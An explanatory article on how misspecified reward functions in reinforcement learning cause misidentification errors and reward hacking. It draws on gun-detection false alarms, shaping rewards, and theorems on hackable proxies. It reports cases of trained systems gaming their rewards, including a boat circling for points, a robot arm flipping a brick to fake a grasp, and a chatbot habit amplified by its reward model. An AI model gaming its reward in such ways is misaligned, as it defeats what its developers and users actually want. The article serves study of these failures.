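# How misspecified reward functions cause misidentification errors in reinforcement learning

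## Reinforcement learning, rewards and identification errors

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. A developer may write the reward function by hand or have another model learn it from people's judgements. Either way, it may give its highest scores to behaviour the developer does not want. Training then produces a system that scores well but makes systematic errors, because those errors earn reward or lose too little of it. Some of these are identification errors, in which the system mistakes one kind of thing for another, such as a harmless visitor for an intruder or a guess for knowledge.

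Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train robots, driving systems, and programs that play Go and backgammon. AI companies use a version of it to train the language models behind chatbots.

### States, actions, policies and returns

At each moment, a robot vacuum cleaner trained by reinforcement learning is in some *state*, meaning the information its sensors and memory supply, such as its position, its battery charge and the dust under the brush. It then takes an *action*, such as driving on, turning or going back to the charger. After each action, the reward function produces a number, perhaps +1 for every gram of dust collected and −20 if the battery dies in the middle of the room. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It may be a simple table or a large neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers), and it may give either one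 fixed action or a probability for each available action.

Training aims at the *return*, which is the total reward over time. A common definition discounts rewards that come later:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on, while γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer sets. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after the third action adds 8.1 to the return. A trip to the charger can be the best action even though it collects no dust, because it raises the return by avoiding the −20 later and making more collecting possible.

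A reinforcement learning system learns without being shown the right action. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, the reward function scores what happens, and the training procedure shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns. The procedure also has to keep trying actions whose worth is still unknown, even though this loses some reward, because a policy that always repeated its best action so far would never find a better one. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare this with walking around in search of a mobile phone signal. The signal indicator shows how good the reception is where the caller is standing but not which way to walk, so the caller has to try other places. A caller who finds a good one remembers it and goes straight there next time.

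Many image classifiers learn differently, by *supervised learning*. The developer collects examples labelled with the correct answer, such as a photograph labelled "firearm", and the training procedure looks for a function whose outputs match the labels. For tasks with a fixed set of categories, the usual measure of disagreement is the 0/1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for any wrong one. The aim is to minimize the average loss over the cases the system will meet, so common cases affect this average more than rare ones.

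In supervised learning the cases come from a fixed source, but in reinforcement learning the system's own choices determine which cases it meets. A robot vacuum cleaner that never enters the kitchen, for example, gathers no experience of kitchens. A supervised learner also has to predict well across all the cases, while a reinforcement learner only needs to find the choice with the highest reward, which it can do without estimating accurately how bad the other choices are. Barto and Dietterich point out that a developer can turn any supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by giving larger rewards for smaller losses. There is no general way to do the reverse. A system that classifies things may therefore have learned by either method.

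### True reward and proxy reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that, in practice, it is often more accurate to regard the reward function as a stand-in for the goal than as the goal itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) build their mathematical model on this distinction in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. One function, the *true reward*, expresses the designer's preferences among outcomes. It is too complex for anyone to write down exactly, so the system optimizes an approximation, the *proxy reward*.

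Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the gap with a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants this done within a certain time, without damage to the mug or anything around it. The software might use a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and deducts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place, but includes no penalty for breakage. Rudner and Toner call what the robot does once it is running the *revealed specification*, since this may reveal a fault in the formula.

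Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) explain in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that developers use a proxy because it may be easier to measure or easier to optimize than the true reward. Their example of a reward that is hard to measure is the well-being of a recommender system's users, which engineers replace with clicks or watch time. A reward can be hard to optimize because reinforcement learning works by trial and error. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an untrained policy may never reach it, and developers are then tempted to reward steps along the way.

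A good proxy usually tracks the goal, at least under familiar conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a traffic simulation in which the true reward is the negative total commute time of all vehicles and the proxy is average speed. With typical human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But training may find a policy that drives differently, and the correlation may not hold for that policy. Other proxies base the reward on an instrument's output. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) mentions a sensor reading in place of a physical state and a classifier's score in place of an outcome.

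The proxy need not be a hand-written formula. Marklund and colleagues note that, for a system that writes software, it might be the number of unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program) that the code passes. It might also come from a neural network, called a *reward model*, that has learned to predict which of two alternatives a person would choose.

*Reward misspecification* is a difference between the proxy and the true reward that changes which behaviour scores best. Doubling every number in a reward function is harmless because the same behaviour still scores best. When a reward is misspecified, a policy may then earn high proxy reward through behaviour that scores badly on the true reward, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

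Experiments need a formula for the true reward as well as the proxy, because otherwise nobody could measure the harm caused by optimizing the proxy. Pan and colleagues trained each policy on a proxy and then scored it with a second formula representing what the designer wanted. Developers outside the laboratory rarely have a second formula. If they had one that was easy to compute and optimize, they would normally train on it.

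### False positives and false negatives

A *misidentification error* occurs when a system assigns a case to the wrong category. A gun detector makes a *false positive* when it reports a gun that is not there, and a *false negative* when it fails to report one that is.

On October 20, 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection software flagged a student outside Kenwood High School in Maryland who had been eating Doritos while he waited for a ride home. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), four students allege in a lawsuit that the software estimated a 90 percent probability of a firearm. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the student's hand movements, together with the object's position and the way it reflected light, had set off the alert. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the alert and passed it on. Safety officials cancelled it by 7:06 p.m., two minutes after it came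 in, according to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). The principal nevertheless reported it to the school's police officer at 7:17, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. The students allege that officers drew their guns and handcuffed them. The software's error therefore led to an armed response only after several people had handled the alert.

The false negative occurred in January 2025, when a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. A school district spokesperson said the shooter was too far from the school's cameras for their AI system to detect the pistol, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). An injured student has since sued Omnilert over the failure, but the allegations remain unproven.

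Neither case is evidence of a faulty reward function, but both show how a probability becomes an identification. Omnilert's software estimates how likely a threat is and sends an alert to the company's reviewers only if the estimate meets a set threshold. A lower threshold would catch more guns but raise more false alarms. Where to set it depends on how bad a missed gun is compared with a false alarm, which can't be determined from camera footage.

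The number of errors depends on how a false positive is defined. The students' lawsuit alleges that more than 99 percent of the alerts in Baltimore County schools were false positives. Matthews reports a narrower finding by the inspector general, that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025 required police notification. Some of the others involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert about a replica is a false positive if the system is meant to detect firearms, but not if it is meant to detect any object that somebody should check.

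The similar phrase *reward misidentification* means something different. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) use it for a failure to infer the reward itself. The learned reward predicts people's preferences accurately, even on comparisons held out from training, but a policy trained on it performs poorly under the true reward. In one of their simulations, a robot had to feed a patient with a spoon, and the learned reward gave a higher score to moving the spoon behind the patient's head than to feeding the patient. This is a mistake about what deserves a high score. A wrongly inferred reward may cause misidentification errors, but a system can also make them without a learned reward.

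Even a correct reward does not guarantee the right behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system does what its developers want throughout training and testing but has learned a different goal, and the difference shows only after release.

### A guard system at a gate

A hypothetical guard system at the gate of a fenced site illustrates these ideas. For each visitor, the system uses camera images and other sensor data to estimate p, the probability that the visitor is an intruder. It then either calls an armed response or lets the visitor pass. The state is the sensor data, which p summarizes, and the policy is the rule that turns p into an action. Each visit ends after one action and one reward, so the return is that reward.

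Suppose the developer considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a missed intruder, because an armed team that confronts a harmless person may kill someone, while an intruder who gets through this gate still faces a locked building. The true reward then includes a penalty of 9 for each false alarm and 1 for each missed intruder, but the reward function the developer writes gives a penalty of 1 for either error.

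| Action | Visitor | Result | True reward | Written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call armed response | Intruder | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Call armed response | Harmless | False positive | −9 | −1 |
| Let pass | Intruder | False negative | −1 | −1 |
| Let pass | Harmless | Correct | 0 | 0 |

This mistake is easy to make. The written reward is the negative of the 0/1 loss used in supervised learning, and a developer who thinks of the job as getting the answer right could write it without noticing that it weights the two errors equally. The 9 exists only in the developer's judgement, so the training procedure has no access to it. How high p must be before a call is the better action depends on the penalties, and the two rewards give different thresholds, which are calculated later.

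Suppose the system calls an armed team to deal with a delivery driver. The fault could lie in the reward, with the wrong penalties set for the two errors. In that case p may still be accurate, or *calibrated*, meaning that about seven in ten visitors with a p of 0.7 really are intruders. Or the fault could lie in the data, because the examples from which the system learned to estimate p may differ systematically from the people who come to this gate, which would make p inaccurate. A single false alarm does not prove that there is a fault, because even when p is accurate and stands at 0.95, one visitor in twenty is harmless.

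## How developers come to write the wrong reward

The developer of the guard system considered a false alarm nine times as bad as a missed intruder, but set the penalty for both to 1. Debugging wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the program does what the developer wrote. Most wrong rewards begin this way, with a choice that seemed reasonable at the time.

### Wrong weights, wrong measures and narrow scope

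Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake and explain them with road traffic. Suppose a city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, since hard acceleration raises carbon emissions. The true reward might be

true reward = −(commute time) − w × (acceleration)

where w is the weight on acceleration. If the developer sets w too low, the proxy contains everything the city cares about but in the wrong proportions, and the best-scoring policy pays for slightly faster trips with too much carbon. This is *misweighting*. The guard system's equal penalties are another case of it.

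An *ontological* misspecification uses a different measurement to capture the same concept, such as measuring congestion by average speed instead of commute time. Average speed can rise while some commutes get longer, if slowing some drivers lets others go faster. If ten cars all drive at 80 km/h, the average is 80. If nine drive at 100 and the tenth stands still, the average rises to 90, but the tenth driver never gets home. At the gate, a developer might reward the system whenever a visitor runs from the armed team, assuming that intruders run. Frightened delivery drivers run too, so the system would earn points for misidentifying them as intruders.

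A reward function has a *scope* misspecification when it measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. A city that can't afford to monitor speeds on every road might monitor only the highways, and a policy could then raise its score by moving congestion onto local streets. A guard system's reward has the same fault if its developer counts a false alarm only when the visitor files a complaint.

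Pan and colleagues built nine wrong proxies for their experiments: four were misweightings, four were ontological and one was a mistake of scope. These categories can overlap. Pan and colleagues class a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost as ontological, but it could also be called a misweighting with a weight of zero. Whether a proxy is wrong can depend on whose goals count. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy measures the patient's health risk, while the true reward is the expected cost of treatment, because a patient with little money may choose the cheapest plan over the safest. For a richer patient, health risk might be the true reward.

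Developers can easily leave something out of a reward function because nothing in the formula shows that it is missing. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reward for a self-driving car that includes progress towards the destination but not the passengers' comfort. The car may then learn to accelerate and brake violently. Developers can also count something twice. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car, so a developer who includes both gives that damage more weight than intended.

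### Rewards for progress

Some wrong rewards start as an attempt to help the system learn. When the reward for finishing the task comes too rarely to learn from, developers may add *shaping rewards*, which are extra points for behaviour that usually leads towards success. The system trains on

R′ = R + F

where R is the reward for the task itself and F is the shaping reward. The developer hopes that the best policy under R′ is also the best policy under R.

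In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a system to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to four positions in a row, A, B, C and D, with the goal beyond D. Each move left or right costs 1 point, except the move from D to the goal, which earns 100. With the discount factor γ at 1, the best policy is to ride straight from A to the goal, which earns 97 points in total.

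Suppose a developer now adds a bonus of 3 points for every move to the right from A, B or C, and leaves the final move from D to the goal at 100. Each of those moves right earns 2 points and a move left still costs 1, so riding from A to B and back earns 1 point. Without discounting, the straight ride from A earns 106 points, but every round trip before it adds another point and the number of round trips is unlimited, so the best policy never reaches the goal. A lower γ can hide the fault. At 0.99, riding back and forth forever is worth about 51 points and the straight ride about 103, so the straight ride is still better. At 0.999, riding back and forth is better, at about 501 points to 106.

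Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add a bonus safely. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and sets the shaping reward for a move from s to s′ at

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Every policy that is optimal with this shaping reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The reason is that the potentials of all the states in between cancel out when the return adds up the shaping rewards. After n moves from a starting state s₀ to a state sₙ, their discounted sum is

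γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the system keeps running, the term with γⁿ shrinks towards zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The shaping reward therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best.

For the bicycle, Klassen uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal. A move right still earns 2 points, but a move left now loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did without a bonus. Every route from A to the goal, however long, earns 9 points more than it did without a bonus.

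Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that no other kind of added term is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, explains that the converse relies on an assumption about which moves between states are possible, and that later work has weakened this assumption. Another kind of bonus may therefore be harmless in a particular environment, but the developer has to show that it is.

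Robotics researchers have mostly kept to ordinary shaping, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*. In that paper's tests on a humanoid robot, potential-based terms made learning only marginally faster. But they were much less sensitive to the size of the bonus, which helps a developer who doesn't know how large to make it.

### The boat race and the Lego bricks

In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a system trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that this score would reflect success in the race. The system learned to steer into an isolated lagoon and turn in a large circle, knocking over three targets each time just as they reappeared. Although the boat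 caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course, it scored 20 percent higher, on average, than human players.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that is not potential-based. In the lagoon, the boat keeps returning to the same place and hitting the same targets, and it gains points each time around. A potential-based bonus with γ = 1 would sum to zero over such a loop. But the researchers who trained the boat took the points from an existing game's score rather than adding them to speed up learning, so the case is also an ontological mistake, with points standing in for racing.

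In the Lego case the researchers did write the shaping rewards themselves. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. With a reward only for stacked bricks, the system made no progress on the full task from its normal starting positions. They therefore added smaller rewards for the stages before stacking:

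| Stage | Test | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Fingertips close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | First brick on top of the second | 1.00 |

The full version also included rewards that rose smoothly as the gripper approached the brick and as the brick approached its place on the stack.

Popov and colleagues reasoned that the first brick could only be 3 cm above the table if the arm was holding it. However, one version of the reward they tried during design measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the system learned to collect the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which flipping raises. The developers wanted a stacked brick but rewarded a high bottom face, so the reward function misidentified a flipped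 brick as a grasped one. Training made this false positive more frequent because it earned reward.

Another version produced a system that held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because stacking meant giving up the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. In a third failure, the system learned a grip that was useless for stacking. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller description of success, in which the brick's top face must be above its bottom face and its bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. A developer can easily forget one of these conditions, because people picture a stacked brick the right way up.

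Popov and colleagues did train policies that got the arm to stack the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. They also managed without the intermediate rewards by starting some training attempts partway through a successful run, so that the system reached the final reward often enough to learn from it.

### Means treated as ends

In chess, a developer can write the reward exactly. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) assigns 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position, ignoring draws. Winning is a *terminal* goal, which the player wants for its own sake. Protecting the queen earns nothing because it is an *instrumental* goal, which matters only as a means of winning. Outside such games, it is hard to distinguish the two kinds of goal, and a developer who rewards progress deliberately combines them.

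*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that mixing even a little of an instrumental goal into the reward can produce the worst possible behaviour. This can happen even though the system is rewarded for reaching the same states that people pass through on their way to success.

Their definition uses two functions of the state. The true reward r(s) is what the state is worth in itself. The value V(s) measures how good the state is as a starting point: it is the expected total, from s onwards under the best policy, of the amounts by which each reward exceeds or falls short of the long-run average. A proxy r̂ *conflates* reward and value if there are numbers c > 0, k, and β between 0 and 1 (but not 0) such that

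cr̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

The right-hand side mixes reward and value, and β, the degree of conflation, is value's share of the mixture. The constants c and k allow for rescaling the proxy or adding the same amount in every state, neither of which changes the best policy. At β = 1 the proxy is the value function, so means count fully as ends.

Their example has three states. The system spends most of its time in the *common state*, where the reward is 0. From there it can try to move to the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε. At the instrumental goal, it can stay as long as it likes or move to the *terminal goal*, where the reward is a large number M. After the terminal goal, it returns to the common state.

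Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average, made up of 100 in the common state and one in each of the others. The developer copies the true reward but gives the instrumental goal 5 points, a twentieth of M, because it is the only way to the terminal goal. The average rewards per step are then:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round | 0.97 | 1.03 |
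| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

Training on the proxy favours waiting for ever one step before the goal, which is the worst policy available under the true reward. With a bonus of one-twentieth of M, waiting earns more than completing rounds whenever a full round takes more than 21 steps, whatever the size of M. The degree of conflation in this example is only about 0.06, and anything above about 0.02 would have the same effect. Such a small degree is enough because the instrumental goal, despite its negative reward, has almost as high a value as the terminal goal, at about 97 compared with 99 when the value of the common state is set at 0.

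The value function is harmless when used as a potential for reward shaping. Klassen notes that it would even be an ideal potential, since it would make learning easy. A potential-based bonus rewards the change in value, so when γ = 1, a system that stays in the same state receives V(s) − V(s) = 0. If a developer confuses value with reward and uses V(s) as the reward, the system receives V(s) again at every step it stays there.

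According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable if it has highly rewarding states that the system cannot visit often, and valuable states that it can visit often but whose true reward is well below average. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment begins with short periods of resisting a compulsion and builds up to longer ones. If the reward gives points for each short success, the therapist earns no more points once the patient is cured, so the best-scoring therapist may repeat the first exercise indefinitely. Something similar has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A system trained on a reward that was learned from people climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top.

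The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise much more widely, but they leave a general proof to later work and say their definition is probably too strict to fit real rewards exactly. The therapist example illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

### Rewards in published research

Knox and colleagues looked for evidence of how often experts write wrong rewards, which anecdotes cannot show. They examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including all those they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied 10 in detail, mostly by corresponding with the researchers, because only one of the 10 fully described its training problem.

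Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping rewards. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of the lane, others for steering straight or for not changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 in detail, and none of those eight explicitly separated the shaping rewards from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

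Knox and colleagues then compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the crash a higher return. For example, if a hypothetical reward function gives 10 points per kilometre and subtracts 40 for a collision, a car that crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip earns 50 − 40 = 10 points, while a parked car earns 0.

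Raising the penalty to 100 would put the parked car ahead, but the reward might still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues calculated the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have equal returns:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

With the penalty at 100, a successful trip earns 100 points and a crash halfway earns −50, so p is 1/3. The reward favours driving as long as the car completes more than one trip for every two crashes, which means it crashes less than once every 10 kilometres. Moving that limit to one crash per million kilometres would require a penalty of 10 million points. Few people would set the penalty that high if they chose weights that look sensible side by side.

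Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States would score higher by driving than by staying parked. The researchers' estimate of the teenager's crash rate is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply, but the gap is much too large for these qualifications to explain.

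One argument for a small crash penalty is that a beginner crashes constantly, so a severe penalty would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, which makes the leniency part of the training method rather than the definition of good driving.

### Trial and error

Researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed the rewards in eight of the publications. In all eight cases they had used trial and error: they wrote a reward, trained a system, looked at what it did, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92 percent of whom had designed their latest reward this way.

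In one study, researchers watched 30 people write reward functions. The participants came from four US research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had used or studied reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train a system for a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. The goal is for the system to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The participants had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

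From the start, participants could have used a correct reward that gave 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available learning algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97 percent of participants added some shaping, and 53 percent submitted a reward whose best policy failed to do the task properly in at least one layout. The share of valid rewards was 83 percent when food and water were in neighbouring corners and 47 percent when they were in opposite corners.

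Booth and colleagues traced many of the invalid rewards to one way of thinking. Most participants, 83 percent, ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a score to match. One of them chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, because the return adds up rewards over time. A system that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 points on most steps, while a trip to the food risks −1 for every step of the way back. This has the same structure as the three-state example, with water as the means and food as the end. The order of the rewards looks sensible, since being hungry but not thirsty is better than being both. Only about 30 percent of the participants said anything to suggest they were thinking about how rewards accumulate.

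Trial and error also fits a reward to the algorithm that the developer is using. Booth and colleagues retested the participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. With an algorithm called DDQN, one participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 and the submitted one scored 1,031.

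A larger computer experiment supported this. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well systems trained on them did the task, then changed one setting, such as γ, and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated. A developer who sees good behaviour after adjusting a reward may therefore have learned little about whether the reward describes the task. The study covers only one toy problem, and an hour is less time than researchers usually have, but real tasks seldom have a correct reward that fits on one line.

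Language models now do much of this adjusting. They write rewards as code, receive a report on the policies trained with those rewards, and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and notes that the rewards they produce typically far surpass those written by people. Many of the rewards tried along the way still fail. In one round, a model wrote eight rewards for a robot that had to press a button. The policy trained on the best reward succeeded 89 percent of the time, while the policy trained on the worst never succeeded.

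A better search method does not correct a misspecified reward. In a simulated care task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's standard reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. In two other tasks, a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the standard reward, but the two researchers who rated the videos judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the training had caused this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward.

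## How training magnifies an error in the reward

A fault in a reward function usually does little harm until training begins. For example, a humanoid robot may be able to earn high reward by hopping along facing backwards, but an untrained robot is unlikely to do this for long enough to benefit. Training searches for whatever scores highest, so it tends to find the behaviour that the reward function overvalues and make it more frequent.

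### How a small fault becomes a habit

Suppose a system can do a task properly or take a shortcut, and the reward function gives the shortcut a slightly higher score. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the odds of the shortcut by 1.02. A system that starts by taking the shortcut once in a thousand attempts will take it about half the time after 349 rounds, and 999 times in a thousand after 700. The effect builds up because the reward function favors the shortcut in every round. If the scoring errors were random, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the changes would roughly cancel out and the shortcut would stay rare.

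*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar case in ChatGPT. Several versions of the chatbot began to bring up goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward model that was meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality but scored answers that mentioned such creatures above similar answers that didn't. Models trained on those scores mentioned creatures more often. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models, and this strengthened the habit.

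Longer training does not correct an error in the reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes this error from three other sources of error: a model may be too small to represent the best solution, its training data are only a sample of the cases it will meet, and training stops before it reaches the best solution the data allow. Developers can reduce these three errors with larger models, more data and more computing power. But all three remedies bring the system closer to the behaviour that maximizes the proxy reward, and the difference between the proxy and the true reward remains.

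The general principle is *Goodhart's law*, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in reward training. At first, behaviour that earns more proxy reward also tends to be better work. Stronger optimization then moves the policy towards unusual behaviour that the proxy measures poorly, and superficial features start to determine the score. The policy often learns shortcuts because they take less effort than the task.

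### Hackable proxies

A developer might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but still safe to optimize. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), proved that such proxies are very rare. They write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

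J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is *hackable* if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may give two policies equal reward when one is better under the true reward, but it never ranks the worse policy higher.

Their example is a household robot whose owner wants the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen cleaned and cares equally about all three. The true reward is one point for each clean room. Suppose the developer considers two simpler proxies, one that counts only the attic and one that counts the attic and the bedroom:

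| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Attic proxy | Attic-and-bedroom proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic proxy is hackable because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic gains a point of proxy reward but loses a point of true reward. With the attic-and-bedroom proxy, no switch between combinations of rooms raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. As a rough rule, a developer can safely leave details out of a proxy if together they matter no more than any single detail it includes.

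This safety disappears once the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. Suppose it cleans all three rooms one day in ten and only the attic on other days. Its average score on the attic-and-bedroom proxy is 1.1, which is higher than the 1 point it would get for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen every day. But its average true reward is only 1.2, compared with 2 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen.

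Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in every finite environment. If policies may involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected return. The simplest version of the proof uses mixtures of the best policy and the worst. As the probability of choosing the best policy rises from 0 to 1, the expected return rises steadily under both rewards. Any other policy therefore matches one mixture under the true reward and one under the proxy. If these are different mixtures, every mixture between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, which makes the pair hackable. In an unhackable pair, both rewards must therefore place each policy at the same point between worst and best, so their rankings are identical.

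In the table, cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has the same true reward as an even mixture of the other two policies, but the same attic-and-bedroom reward as cleaning the attic alone. The one-day-in-ten mixture lies between the even mixture and cleaning the attic alone.

Skalse and colleagues extended the result to policies that make a fresh random choice in each state. It also holds if the developer considers only near-optimal policies, or only policies that rarely act at random. But for a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still ranks some policies above others.

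A hackable proxy does not necessarily cause harm. Suppose the owner instead values a clean attic at 1 point, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, while the proxy gives 1 point for each. This pair is hackable because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. But cleaning all three rooms scores highest under both rewards, so the proxy is not misspecified in the sense used here, and a robot that found the best policy would do what its owner wants. Training may still settle on a worse policy, or pass through worse policies on the way. The definition of hackability also counts pairs of policies that training would never compare. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that its proxy gives no credit for doing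 so. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it does not estimate how often training goes wrong.

### Rewards that leave something out

The harm an incomplete reward can do depends on what it omits and how far the omitted things can deteriorate. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by L attributes, such as clean air or free time, and assume that people always want more of each. A utility function U(s) measures how much people value the state s. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, and C rises with every attribute. Once the world reaches this limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

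The robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because if one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly to increase a rewarded attribute and raise the proxy further.

Reaching the floor is not necessarily a disaster, so the main theorem requires two further conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. That is, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact (closed and bounded) for every u. Under suitable technical assumptions, this holds, for example, if people gain less and less from each further unit of an attribute relative to the resources it uses. The second condition is that at least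 one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. For any level of utility, there is a floor low enough that optimizing the proxy eventually reduces people's utility to that level or below. Changing the training algorithm or the proxy's attributes does not prevent this, as long as the proxy still omits at least one attribute.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. People value four attributes equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the constraint is that their squares add up to no more than 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. With made-up starting values, optimization might go like this:

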